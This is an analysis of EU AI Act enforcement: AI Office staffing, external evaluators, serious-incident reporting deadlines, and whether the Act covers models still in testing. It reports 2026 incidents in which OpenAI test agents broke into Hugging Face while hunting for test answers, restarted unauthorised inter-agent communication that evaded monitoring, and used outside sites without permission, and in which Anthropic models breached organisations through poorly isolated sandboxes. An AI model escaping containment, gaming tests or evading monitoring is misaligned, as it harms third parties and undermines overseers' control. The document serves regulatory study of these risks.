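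Pour Demain, a policy organisation, has recommended at least 160 staff for the supervision of general-purpose models by 2030. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) cites the recommendation but does not explain how Pour Demain calculated it. Epoch AI counts 33 models above the compute threshold, so 40 staff would mean little more than one person per model, and 160 would mean about five. Because these staff would also have to read Model Reports, follow up incidents and send requests for information, even 160 would not be enough for the Office to test every model closely.

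Money has been another constraint. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* compared the Office's €46.5 million in 2025 with the £100 million the British institute started with, using figures from the Center for Future Generations, a think tank. A running budget and starting funds are not strictly comparable, but the institute also had far less to do, since it does not enforce a law. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, attributed part of its success to its freedom from much of the usual government bureaucracy. At least two of the Office's staff moved to the institute in 2025.

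The Office has tried to fill the gap with outside expertise. Alessandro Abate, its Lead Scientific Adviser, works on verification, which aims to establish rigorously that a system will behave as intended. The Office has also hired a consortium to work on hacking risks. According to ITPro's *Capgemini to lead EU consortium for AI safety and cyber risk assessment*, the members are the consultancies Capgemini and Wavestone and France's national testing laboratory, LNE. They will develop tests and carry out technical assessments on demand.

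That contract covers only one of the systemic risks on the Commission's list. Large consultancies also earn money by helping clients adopt AI models, and the Commission would have to consider any contracts a consultancy has with model providers before appointing it for an Article 92 evaluation. ITPro suggests that the work could lead to compulsory audits before models reach the EU market. That would need a change in the law, because the Act does not require the Office to approve a model before its release.

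### Outside and embedded evaluators

Providers will probably still arrange most independent testing themselves, as the Code of Practice normally requires of its signatories. The Office therefore depends on testers it did not choose, and wants a way to judge how good and independent they are.

On 15 July 2026 the AI Office presented a draft system for scoring evaluators to experts from 19 organisations. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, published on 21 October, reports on the discussion. Evaluators should know the relevant field, such as biology or cybersecurity, and how to test models. They should also be independent of the provider in management, finances and operations. Participants welcomed the proposal but asked for clearer criteria, especially on financial and management independence. The Office described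 its views as provisional.

Financial independence will be the hardest to achieve, because the provider usually commissions the evaluation and can choose a different evaluator next time. A public score would help if it discouraged providers from using weak or dependent evaluators. The European Commission reads Article 55 as the basis for using external evaluators, but a provider that hasn't signed the Code could dispute that reading.

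The Office's next workshop, to be held online in January 2027, will cover a more intensive method called embedded evaluation. The European Commission's *Call for participants* defines this as giving qualified outsiders "employee-like access" to a company's internal models, systems, staff and documents over an extended period. Ordinary outside evaluators often see a nearly finished model for a short time before release. Embedded evaluators could see a worrying result months earlier, and might also notice if staff had stopped looking for such results.

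The call, published on 27 November, asks what this access should cover. Its examples include models the company uses only internally, logs of how staff use them, incident records and advance notice of new training methods. The last two would be especially useful for early warning. The Commission can demand employee-level access to a model under Article 92, but the article does not give testers a general right to question staff or stay at the company after an evaluation ends.

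The Office also asks how long evaluators should stay, how to settle disputes over the scope of their work, and whether they should have a waiting period before or after working for a provider. Other questions concern publication. A company might have good reason to withhold details of an unpatched vulnerability, but it could also use confidentiality to delay an embarrassing finding. One idea in the call is that a report should indicate what the company removed and whether the removal affects the conclusions.

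It does not directly address how quickly an evaluator should tell the Office about an urgent danger. A right to publish would not settle this, because a report may appear long after the discovery. An evaluator who could alert the Office on the day of a finding would contribute more to early warning than one who published even a candid report at release.

The workshop will produce ideas but no obligations. Some governments want to go further. Hungary has proposed requiring the companies that develop the most advanced models to host independent evaluators, according to Newsbomb's *Politico για Anthropic*, which covered a meeting of EU digital ministers on 1 December. Unless the law changes, the Office can encourage companies to accept embedded evaluators but probably cannot require them to.

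### Checking what providers declare

The November open letter, which Uuk summarises in the Future of Life Institute's newsletter, was addressed to the European Council, the heads of state or government of the member states. The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain wrote it, joined by two members of the European Parliament, Reinier van Lanschot and Lukas Sieper, and by researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell. They ask the Commission to follow up its information requests with all its powers, from evaluations to fines and the removal of models from the market. They also want the EU to be able to verify what providers declare about their models, such as the compute used and test results.

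The letter is right that the strictest duties depend on providers' own declarations. It treats verification as a matter of capacity, but the two examples raise different problems.

The Office can already check test results. It could ask for the same version of a model, repeat a sample of the provider's tests and compare the scores. The risk ground in Article 92 would support such a check on a systemic-risk model if the test concerned a systemic risk, even if the provider had answered every question. The Office doesn't have enough people, computing equipment or secure facilities to do this regularly. Even a few unannounced checks a year would make providers more careful, since any of them could be checked.

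Training compute is harder to verify. Examining a finished model's weights would show how many parameters it has, but not how many times the company ran the training data through it or how much synthetic data the company generated and threw away. The Office can ask the provider for training records under Article 91, but those come from the company whose declaration it is checking. Article 91 does not cover cloud companies, which may hold better evidence. More staff would therefore help the Office spot an implausible figure, but not necessarily prove it wrong.

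## Serious-incident reports and the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face

The AI Office initiates information requests and evaluations, but providers must report serious incidents without being asked. Article 55(1)(c) of the AI Act requires the provider of a systemic-risk model to track and document serious incidents and to report relevant information about them, along with possible corrective measures, "without undue delay". The reports go to the Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities.

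### What counts as a serious incident

Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunctioning of an AI system that "directly or indirectly" leads to one of these kinds of harm:

- the death of a person, or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of the management or operation of critical infrastructure
- an infringement of obligations under EU law that are intended to protect fundamental rights
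- serious harm to property or the environment

The definition covers indirect causes, but only a narrow range of harms, which must actually occur. If a criminal uses a model to write malicious software that permanently shuts down a power station, that is a serious incident, because the model contributed to it indirectly. If the station's engineers stop the software in time, there is no serious incident, even if the attack nearly succeeded.

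It is unclear how grave the harm must be. The Commission published draft guidance on the definition of a serious incident in September 2025, and law firms have noted its high bar. According to Taylor Wessing (2025), a disruption of infrastructure is "serious" if it creates an imminent threat to life or physical safety. It is "irreversible" if, for instance, physical infrastructure has to be rebuilt or essential data such as patient records cannot be restored. An infringement of fundamental rights counts only if it interferes significantly with those rights on a large scale.

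Freshfields, another law firm, points out that the draft guidance covers only Article 73, which requires makers of high-risk AI systems to report incidents, and not Article 55(1)(c). Model providers can use it as a clue to what the Commission thinks "serious" means, but it does not determine what they have to report.

The Code of Practice adds a category that is not on the Act's list. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* includes a deadline for reporting a "serious cybersecurity breach", which covers cyberattacks and the theft of model weights, including by the model itself. The chapter's glossary provides that the Act's definition prevails wherever the two conflict. A signatory could therefore argue that it has to report a break-in only if the break-in also caused one of the harms in Article 3(49), most plausibly serious harm to property. The Commission could answer that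 the signatory accepted the longer list when it signed. The Commission would have the stronger argument on whether the company kept its promises under the Code, but a voluntary code cannot expand the company's legal duty.

### The Code's deadlines

The Act's only time limit is "without undue delay". Signatories have promised to meet fixed deadlines, which depend on the harm.

| What the model's involvement led to | First report due |
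|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to mental or physical health, infringement of fundamental-rights obligations, or serious harm to property or the environment | 15 days |

The shortest deadlines are for harms that can spread while officials wait for a report, which is probably why companies must report a cyberattack sooner than a death. Each deadline runs from when the company becomes aware that its model was involved, not from when the harm occurs. Reasonably likely involvement is enough to require a report. The Code allows later reports in "exceptional circumstances", which it does not define.

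After the first report, the company has to keep the Office informed until it has dealt with the incident.

| Report | When | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| First | Within the deadline for the type of harm | The dates of the incident, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model involved and the evidence of its involvement, the company's response, and any action it recommends to the authorities |
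| Intermediate | At least every four weeks while the incident is unresolved | Updates, and whatever the company has learned about the remaining items |
| Final | Within 60 days after the incident is resolved | Everything above, an analysis of the root cause, and any related patterns that the company found while monitoring the model after release |

A company that lacks some of this information can note what is missing and still report on time, so it has no reason to delay its first report until its investigation ends. That report includes the company's recommendations to the authorities, which are the most useful part for preventing further harm. The root-cause analysis explains which inputs and outputs led to the harm and which safeguards failed. Officials would want it before the same thing happens to another company's model, but the company may need months to complete it. The 60 days begin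 when the incident is resolved, which happens only once the company has taken corrective measures.

The Code states that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* compares this to the rules on personal-data breaches, where notifying the authority does not automatically lead to a penalty, but doubts whether the principle will hold in practice. That doubt is fair, because nothing prevents the Office from using the facts in a report as a reason to ask further questions.

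Companies that have not signed the Code's safety chapter, such as Meta, have no fixed number of days to report a serious incident. The Commission would have to show that a particular delay was "undue".

### What the definition leaves out

Three kinds of information that would help with early warning fall outside the definition. One is the near miss, which the Code defines as a situation in which a serious incident "could have, but ultimately did not, materialise". Signatories have to include near misses in a report only if they form part of a pattern connected to a serious incident that did happen, so a company that has only near misses does not have to report them.

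In aviation, by contrast, a 2014 EU regulation requires airlines and pilots to report events that could endanger an aircraft if not corrected, normally within 72 hours, even if nobody was hurt. Küsters notes in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that accident investigators also look into test flights, and asks whether the AI Office could set up something similar. Aviation authorities know from decades of experience which small failures come before crashes, but nobody yet knows which odd behaviour by a model matters, so an unrestricted duty to report near misses might overwhelm the Office's small staff.

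The definition also leaves out dangerous abilities that a company finds in its own tests. If testers discover that an unreleased model can plan an attack on a water system, there is no serious incident because nobody has been harmed. The company has to describe the finding in its Model Report, which is not due until release. The gap is large enough that even the hacking ability that kept Claude Mythos from general release was not a serious incident.

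The last omission is harm below the listed level. Suppose an agent, a program in which a model carries out tasks on its own, deletes a hospital's appointment records, and staff restore them from a backup the next morning. Under the draft guidance, the disruption would not count as irreversible, so the provider probably has nothing to report unless a patient suffered serious harm.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a public monitor that labels events as either incidents or hazards. Its entry on the break-in, *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), bases its label on a malfunction during testing that led directly to a cyberattack. The monitor relies on press reports and AI-written summaries, so it cannot replace a company's own account, but unlike the Act's reporting duty, it has a category for events that have not yet done damage.

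### Who knew what about the break-in

Hugging Face runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. From 11 to 13 July 2026, AI agents broke into part of its systems. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that the agents carried out tens of thousands of automated actions over the weekend. They belonged to OpenAI, which was testing its models' hacking skills, and they were looking for the answers to the test.

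Two OpenAI staff described an earlier incident at the Black Hat security conference on 5 August, in a talk that Küsters summarises. Before the break-in, OpenAI found that agents under test were sharing information with one another in a way it had not authorised, and stopped them. Within two days, a model that was still running had restarted the exchange. OpenAI's monitoring system had missed the behaviour, and staff found it only because they were looking into an unrelated outage.

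Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and reported it to law enforcement. On 16 July it published a security notice describing an attack by an autonomous AI agent, but it did not know whose agent it was. According to the German broadcaster DW, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, later wrote that the company had suspected one of the leading AI developers because the agent was so sophisticated.

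OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents on 20 July and announced this the next day. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* counts five days between Hugging Face's notice and the announcement. For most of that time, Hugging Face and the police were looking for an attacker that OpenAI had not yet recognised as its own.

Hugging Face at first told the public much more than OpenAI did. On 29 July, Fortune's *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (2026) contrasted Hugging Face's detailed account with OpenAI's short list of points. On 26 August, OpenAI published its technical report, and METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, published a report on its investigation of the agents' behaviour. Full details of the cause became public more than six weeks after the break-in.

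### The deadlines under two readings

Lawyers disagree about whether OpenAI had to report any of this to the AI Office. Hannes Bastians and Maarten Herbosch conclude in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (2026) that it did, but warn that future incidents may not have to be reported. Küsters thinks OpenAI probably did not have to report the break-in, because the model was unreleased and the test was internal. The answer depends partly on whether the Act covers models that are still being tested.

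It also depends on the model. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* notes that OpenAI attributed the break-in chiefly to an unreleased research model. But GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. GPT-5.6 had come out earlier in July, and the European Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, stresses that Sol was on sale in Europe.

The table assumes that the break-in was reportable and that OpenAI first became aware of its models' involvement on 20 July.

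| Date | What happened | What the Code would have required |
|---|---|---|
| 11–13 July | The agents break into Hugging Face | Nothing yet |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing its source | Nothing, unless OpenAI already suspected its own agents |
| 20 July | OpenAI traces the attack to its agents | The deadline starts to run |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public | |
| 25 July | | First report due, if this was a cybersecurity breach |
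| 4 August | | First report due, if it counted only as serious harm to property |
| 22 August | | Intermediate report due, if the first came on 25 July and the incident was unresolved |
| 26 August | OpenAI and METR publish their technical reports | |
| 60 days after resolution | | Final report due |

If OpenAI had reasonable grounds to suspect its agents when it read Hugging Face's notice on 16 July, every date for the first report is four days earlier, and the earliest is 21 July. Outsiders cannot tell what its staff suspected that week.

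On the other reading, the right-hand column is empty, and the Office would have had to rely on public statements and whatever OpenAI chose to add. The same result could follow regardless of the model's status. Nobody died, Hugging Face contained the attack, and, according to the OECD's summary, the agents stole no customer data. On a strict reading of Article 3(49), it is hard to find a listed harm unless the compromised systems count as seriously damaged property.

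The choice between the readings matters less for speed than one might expect. OpenAI went public four days before the five-day deadline would have run out, so a report sent on the last permitted day would have added nothing about who was responsible. But officials would have learned the chain of events from it a month before the technical report came out, since OpenAI left this out of its first public statements. Neither reading would have given the Office any notice before 11 July. The earlier episode, when OpenAI stopped its agents from sharing information, was at most a near miss. A report on the break-in would have had to include it in the chain of events, but it did not need a report of its own.

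If the break-in was reportable, the Commission could not have fined a provider for reporting late when the five-day deadline passed, because its power to fine providers began eight days later, on 2 August.

### What OpenAI told the AI Office

OpenAI did report the Hugging Face break-in to the Office, as Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, published on 18 September, and Bastians and Herbosch confirm. Euractiv gives no date for the notification, so it is unclear whether OpenAI met the 25 July deadline. The notification also doesn't show that OpenAI accepted that the law required it, since the company may simply have thought it wiser to report.

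The record is less clear for two other incidents that became public in September. Four security researchers, Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen, found that agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's had taken over DseWiki, a dormant German website for software developers. ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI tras el uso de una web* (2026) reports that they counted 14,666 edits by 3,103 agents between 11 May and 2 July. The agents left results and hints on the site for later agents, and some also tried to exploit its security flaws.

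OpenAI confirmed the case on 5 September. Two days later, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier answered questions about it and confirmed that the Commission had received an incident report from OpenAI, but declined to say when. The Next Web took this to mean a report about the wiki, but Euractiv wrote on 18 September that OpenAI had not reported the wiki. One possible explanation is that Regnier, who was quoted as mentioning "an incident report" without naming the incident, meant the one about Hugging Face, though the context makes the wiki more likely.

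If OpenAI sent the Office a report on the wiki, the date of that report would matter. According to The Next Web, Reuters had established that OpenAI's leadership knew about the wiki weeks before the company commented publicly. A report sent in August would suggest that the reporting system was working out of public view. A report sent only after the researchers had published would have come too late to inform the Office.

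The other incident involved RubyGems, an online registry from which programmers download software. Outside researchers wrote on 11 September that OpenAI's agents had targeted it in May and tried to exploit a newly discovered flaw. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm the attempts to exploit flaws. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the Office knew of the incident and was in contact with the company but had received no formal report.

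Euractiv infers that OpenAI may interpret "serious incident" fairly narrowly, since the one event it clearly reported was also the worst. That interpretation is defensible under the text of the Act. The wiki episode caused no measurable harm, and neither did the RubyGems episode, if OpenAI's account of it is right. According to The Next Web, there is no obvious deadline for reporting unintended model behavior that has no concrete consequences.

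Yet these lesser episodes could have served as a warning. OpenAI's agents were using outside websites without permission in May and June, and some were reportedly probing them for weaknesses. In July, the company's agents broke into Hugging Face. An official who had read about the wiki in June would have had a reason to ask OpenAI how it confined its agents during tests, while it could still have changed its precautions.

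OpenAI could have filed such a report only if it had known about the wiki, and outside researchers, not its own monitoring, uncovered it. Under the Code, a company's deadline does not start until it is aware of an incident, so the company that watches its agents most closely will have the most to report. The Code tries to offset this by requiring signatories to look for incidents, including in media and police reports, social media posts, research papers and incident databases. Those sources show incidents that somebody else has already noticed. The Code's other methods mostly concern models on the market and would not necessarily cover agents inside a company's own tests.

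On 16 September, OpenAI disclosed further cases of what it calls misalignment, meaning that a model took actions nobody expected, and announced an internal framework for reporting such cases faster. The framework may produce more warnings than the Act does. But OpenAI can change its own rules, and they do not bind other developers.

### Anthropic's disclosure of 30 July

Nine days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had broken into outside organisations. According to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026), three Claude models breached three real organisations during cybersecurity tests because a configuration mistake had left supposedly isolated test environments connected to the internet. The incidents went back to April.

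The same question about models under test applies here, and the harm is just as difficult to classify. Up to about three months passed between the earliest breach and Anthropic's disclosure, whereas OpenAI announced its role eight days after the break-in ended. That does not prove that Anthropic was slow to report, because the Code's reporting deadline runs from the day the company became aware of its model's involvement. A company can overlook a breach for months if it believes that its test environment is cut off from the outside world.

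The table sets out the four cases in the order in which they began.

| Incident | When it happened | How it became public | Report to the AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models breach three organisations | From April | Anthropic disclosed it on 30 July | No separate confirmation |
| OpenAI's agents target RubyGems | May | Outside researchers published on 11 September | None by 18 September |
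| OpenAI's agents take over a German wiki | 11 May to 2 July | Outside researchers published, and OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September | Accounts conflict |
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | 11 to 13 July | Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI its own role on 21 July | Yes, on an unknown date |

Virkkunen said only in general terms that the Commission had received reports from the companies, which leaves the Anthropic case unsettled. OpenAI and Anthropic both gave the Office documents voluntarily. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that the Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests.

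All four incidents were over before the public heard of them and, as far as anyone knows, before the Office did. Outsiders made three of them public before the developer did.

### Whistleblowers and complaints

The Office also accepts information from people other than the provider, through three formal channels that Help Net Security describes.

| Channel | Who may use it | What it covers | Anonymous? |
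|---|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower tool | People with a professional connection to a provider, such as engineers, contractors and compliance staff | General-purpose models, and AI systems that the Office supervises | Yes |
| Complaint under Article 89(2) | Companies that build an AI system on another company's model | Suspected breaches of Articles 53 to 55, including the duties on incident reporting and cybersecurity | No |
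| General complaints tool under Article 85 | Any person or organisation | AI systems that the Office supervises, but not the duties of model providers | No |

The whistleblower tool is the best suited to early warning. Before anyone has died or infrastructure has been damaged, an employee can report anything that might endanger health, fundamental rights or public trust, which could include a worrying test result or a near miss that managers have decided not to disclose. The tool accepts reports in any EU language and gives the sender a secure inbox, so officials can ask follow-up questions without learning the sender's identity. If OpenAI's leaders did know about the wiki for weeks, some of their staff presumably knew too and could have used the tool to report it.

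Anonymity matters because legal protection may not reach the people who know most. Article 87 of the Act applies the EU's whistleblower directive to reports of infringements, but many of the engineers who run tests at OpenAI and Anthropic work in the United States, where the directive offers little help if their employer dismisses them. Measure 8.3 of the Code lists not retaliating against whistleblowers as an example of a healthy risk culture, which is weaker than a promise not to retaliate. Even if a report is anonymous, an employer may be able to guess who in a small team wrote it from what it contains.

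In July 2025, the experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter recommended that whistleblowers who contact the Office be able to communicate anonymously and have the same rights as those who use national channels, with deadlines for a response, clear rules on trade secrets and the option of going public. The anonymous inbox meets the first request, but an employee who warns of a release next week also needs to know how soon somebody will read the message.

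The complaints channel for companies that build on a model is narrower. The company must explain why it qualifies and make a reasoned case that the provider has broken one of its duties, so strange behaviour by the model is not enough on its own. If a firm's customer-service agent keeps trying to open files it doesn't need, the firm would have to connect this to a breach such as an inadequate risk assessment, which it has never seen. The company must also give its name, and because its own product depends on the provider, it may prefer to complain to the provider instead. Still, these companies see models working every day in settings the developer never tested, so they may be the first to notice a new kind of failure.

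Signatories of the Code have promised to tell users and other third parties about any direct channels for reporting incidents to the company or the Office. OpenAI's web form for matters under the Act, *Submit an EU AI Act inquiry*, accepts requests for model documentation and complaints about copyright. It refers people who want to report a security issue or incident to the company's procedure for disclosing software vulnerabilities. That procedure suits a security researcher better than, for example, a doctor who suspects that a chatbot's advice has injured a patient.

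None of the Office's three channels fits the people who brought the OpenAI cases to light. Being the victim of the July attack gave Hugging Face no right to complain under Article 89(2), which is reserved for companies that build on a model. The researchers who found the wiki did not work for OpenAI, and the general complaints tool does not cover the duties of model providers. They could write to the Office as any member of the public can, or take their evidence to a member of the scientific panel, which could send an alert if 31 of its 60 experts voted for it.

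## Whether the Act covers models still under test, and the inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic

Lawyers disagree about whether OpenAI had to report the July break-in at Hugging Face, mostly because they disagree about whether the AI Act applies to a model that its developer is still testing. If the Act does not apply, the Commission has little basis for questioning the developer about the test, asking for safer tests or imposing a fine. The Commission may soon have to defend its view in a formal case, because it has questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about the attacks their models carried out and reportedly plans to open proceedings against both.

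### The case that tests fall outside the Act

Three provisions exclude research and testing in some form:

- Article 2(6) excludes AI systems and models that someone has developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development".
- Article 2(8) excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on AI systems or models before they come on the market or into service. This exclusion does not extend to testing in real-world conditions.
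- Article 3 leaves models used for research, development or prototyping before their release out of the definition of a general-purpose AI model.

Article 2(6) is unlikely to help OpenAI or Anthropic, because they test models in order to sell them, not solely for science. Article 2(8) fits their situation much better. In July, OpenAI was measuring how well its agents could exploit software flaws, and it attributed the break-in chiefly to an unreleased research model.

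The Act's basic concepts support the same conclusion. It applies to companies that place general-purpose models on the Union market, which means first supplying them there as part of a commercial activity, whether paid or free. If a model has never left the company, there is arguably no provider to owe any duties. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) quotes Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, who calls the Act "product legislation" for this reason and sees no clear consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply to models still in testing.

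Product law usually applies to products on the market rather than those still being tested. A carmaker needs approval for the cars it sells, but a prototype on a private test track does not have to meet the same rules. If the prototype crashes through the fence and hits a house, the homeowner relies on criminal law and the ordinary rules on damages. Hacking is also a crime in every member state, whoever does it, but prosecutors normally have to prove that a person intended it.

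The objection is strongest when the Commission wants to impose a fine. EU courts require a clear legal basis for a penalty, and a company could fairly complain if the Commission fined it for a test that Article 2(8) appears to exempt.

### The Commission's life-cycle reading

The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 treat a model's development and use as a single life cycle. In September 2026 the Commission told Tech Policy Press, which published Soares' article, that the duty to assess and reduce systemic risks applies "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". The guidelines are not binding, but the Act itself offers support for this view:

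- Article 55 requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from "the development, the placing on the market, or the use" of a model. Most development happens before release.
- Under Recital 115, a provider should report a serious incident if "the development or use" of its model causes one.
- Article 52 requires a provider to notify the Commission once it knows that a model will pass the compute threshold, which can be before training ends. If the Act applied to nothing before release, this duty would have little purpose.
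- According to Recital 97, systemic-risk models "should always be subject to the relevant obligations", because of the harm they could do.

The argument from Article 52 is the best of these because it rests on an article of the Act and shows that the legislators wanted the Commission to know about some models while they were still in training. Opponents can answer that this was a specific exception, and that the legislators would have written others if they had wanted them. They can also read Article 55 more narrowly, so that a company that releases a model must by then have dealt with the risks that arose while building it, but a company that never releases the model has no obligations under it.

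The recitals are weaker support because they cannot override an article. Recital 97 also repeats the exception in Article 3, which supports the opposing view.

The life-cycle reading fits the purpose of these rules better than it fits the wording of Article 2(8). A company that began to assess a model's hacking ability only on the day of release would be too late to prevent much harm. But the Commission would have to persuade a court that Article 55 limits an exclusion that covers "any" testing, and it is not clear that it could.

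### A narrower position since October

Officials have recently described the Commission's position more cautiously. In early October, spokesman Thomas Regnier told AFP, in a report carried by The New Indian Express, that the Commission can enforce the law from the testing phase onwards if a provider suffers a loss of control that affects the EU's internal market. His examples were cyberattacks and biological or chemical misuse. A Commission official quoted by the Italian site Punto Informatico said more explicitly that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act applies if a model leaves its test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face.

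The table compares how the three readings treat a model that its developer has not released.

| Reading | When the duties begin | A dangerous result in a sealed test | A break-out that affects the EU | A break-out that affects only other countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests are excluded | At release | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Life cycle | At the start of the large pre-training run | Covered | Covered | Probably covered |
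| Break-out | When the model escapes and affects the EU market | Not covered | Covered | Not covered |

The Commission's two positions could be consistent if the duties exist throughout the life cycle and the Commission chooses to enforce them only after a break-out. But the official said that the Act "becomes applicable" at that point, which suggests that the law itself does not apply earlier.

The break-out reading has the least support in the Act's text. The closest support is the rule that the exclusion does not cover real-world testing, which Hardwareluxx also mentions. But the Act defines real-world testing as a temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather data. OpenAI meant to run its test in isolation, and nobody planned to test the agents on Hugging Face. To rely on this rule, the Commission would have to argue that a laboratory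 test can become a real-world test by accident.

Under this reading, the Office also could not use the Act to make a developer close an obvious hole in its test environment until a model had escaped through it and affected someone in Europe.

### Models already on sale

The Commission may be able to avoid the dispute for part of the July break-in, because Article 2(8) exempts only tests carried out before a model comes on the market. If GPT-5.6 Sol, which took part in the attack, was already on the market in Europe at the time, OpenAI owed the Article 55 duties for that model during the test. The Commission would still need to show how much Sol contributed, because OpenAI mainly blamed the unreleased model.

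The Act could also cover OpenAI's unreleased research model because the guidelines take a broad view of a model's life cycle. If OpenAI built it from the same pre-training run as a model it was already selling, the Commission could treat the two as one model already on the market. The Office can ask OpenAI how the models are related.

The same approach could work for Anthropic. Its three incidents involved three different Claude models, so the Office would need to find out whether each one was on the EU market on the day of its breach.

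### Models that companies use only internally

A developer usually has its most capable model in-house before releasing it, and may use it internally for months. Under Recital 97, the duties for models should not apply when a company uses its own model for purely internal processes, if those processes are not essential for supplying a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. The Commission's guidelines accordingly count other internal use as placing the model on the market.

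If a developer uses an unreleased model to write much of the code for a chatbot it sells, the Commission could argue that this use is essential to a product, so the developer owes the full set of duties. The argument is much weaker if the same model only helps researchers design its successor. Yet this use may be more worrying, because it could speed up the development of more capable models without any outsider knowing.

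For models with systemic risk, the Commission can again point to Recital 97, under which these models should "always" be subject to the relevant obligations. This wording comes directly after the exception for internal use, so the legislators probably meant it to limit that exception. But recitals are not binding, and the Commission has not yet relied on this one in a published decision against a model developer.

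### The gap that four members of Parliament see

Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, and three other members of the Parliament have warned of "legislative gaps". In the AFP report, they argue that the current rules do "not apply to the research, testing or development phase" and leave Europeans "unprotected". The Commission rejects this for the reason Regnier described.

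The members are partly concerned about compensation. They gave their warning after the EU shelved its plans for AI liability rules. The directive proposed in 2022 would have allowed courts, in certain cases, to presume that a developer's fault had caused the damage, and to order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems.

If an agent escaped from a test and destroyed the database of a small company in Porto, the company would receive none of any fine the Commission imposed on the developer. It would have to sue, and the developer would hold most of the evidence about what went wrong. The EU's new Product Liability Directive would not help, because only natural persons can claim under it. Gori also notes that under this directive a manufacturer can argue that a product left its control against the manufacturer's will. He asks whether it should be enough for an AI developer to say that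 it did not want something to happen, or whether regulators should look at what the developer did to prevent it.

In September Benifei told Soares that the Office could obtain access to models, run independent evaluations, require mitigation, and restrict or recall dangerous models "placed on the EU market". His main complaint was that the Office lacked political backing, resources and technical expertise. The two statements are consistent if the Act's powers are strong for models on the EU market and doubtful before that.

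The claim of a gap is convincing for a model that its developer has never sold, particularly if the model has not yet escaped. It goes too far as a claim about the whole development phase, because providers must notify the Commission of some models before training ends, and a company that tests a model already on sale cannot rely on Article 2(8). But the Commission has described the boundary in different ways, which is a reason for the clearer rules that Benifei wants.

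### Using powers from August on events of July

Even if the Act covers the tests, timing is a problem for the Commission because its enforcement powers began only on 2 August 2026. OpenAI's agents left Hugging Face's systems 20 days before that date, and Anthropic's incidents began in April.

The Commission can probably ask about these events. In *Salumi*, a 1981 case on customs duties, the Court of Justice held that new procedural rules generally apply to matters still open when the rules take effect, while new substantive rules usually do not apply to earlier events. A request for information is procedural, and the obligations it concerns were already in force in July.

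A fine for conduct that ended in July 2026 would be much harder to defend, because the Commission had no power to fine model providers at that time. Article 49 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights forbids a heavier penalty than the one that applied at the time of the offence, and the Court has applied the same principle to fines in competition law.

The Commission could still fine a company for breaches that continued or began after its power to fine took effect on 2 August. If a developer's risk assessment was inadequate in July and still inadequate in September, the breach continued past that date. A failure to report may also continue until the company sends the report, which could matter for the RubyGems episode if the Act required OpenAI to report it. A company that gives misleading answers to a request sent after 2 August commits a new breach.

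The Office has asked the companies what they changed after the incidents, which is legally awkward for them to answer. A company that changed little may be admitting to a breach that continued into August, when fines became possible. Major changes provide evidence that a company's earlier precautions were inadequate, though it can argue that the breach ended before August.

OpenAI and Anthropic could also cite the Commission's promise to be lenient towards signatories in the first year of the Code of Practice. That promise was about implementing the Code gradually, and the Commission would probably reply that it was not meant to excuse attacks on other companies.

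### The questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

At the end of July, a Commission official told reporters that both companies had informed the Commission of the incidents "bilaterally" before going public, according to a news item carried by Euronext. OpenAI would therefore have done so by 21 July, the day after it traced the attack to its agents. That was within the Code's five-day limit, but an informal briefing may not have included everything the Code requires in a first report. The official added that the Commission would consider whether to follow up more formally.

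Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on 14 October that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic.

The best-supported date for the Office's first questions specifically about the incidents is 6 November, because Virkkunen herself told Portuguese journalists on 9 November that specific questions had gone out "last Friday", which the Lisbon newspaper DN identifies as 6 November. Bloomberg places them in October. Constantin lists the topics of the requests reported in October as security, external evaluation and monitoring, the same as in the August letters. The October reports may therefore have described those letters, or a separate request may have followed in October. The French site KultureGeek, in *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*, counts two requests to each company, which fits one in August and one in November.

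With the scientific panel's help, the Office asked about the number of incidents, the models involved and any effects in the EU. According to the European Commission and Uuk, it also asked about changes the companies had since made to their risk assessment and their safety and security practices, and about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

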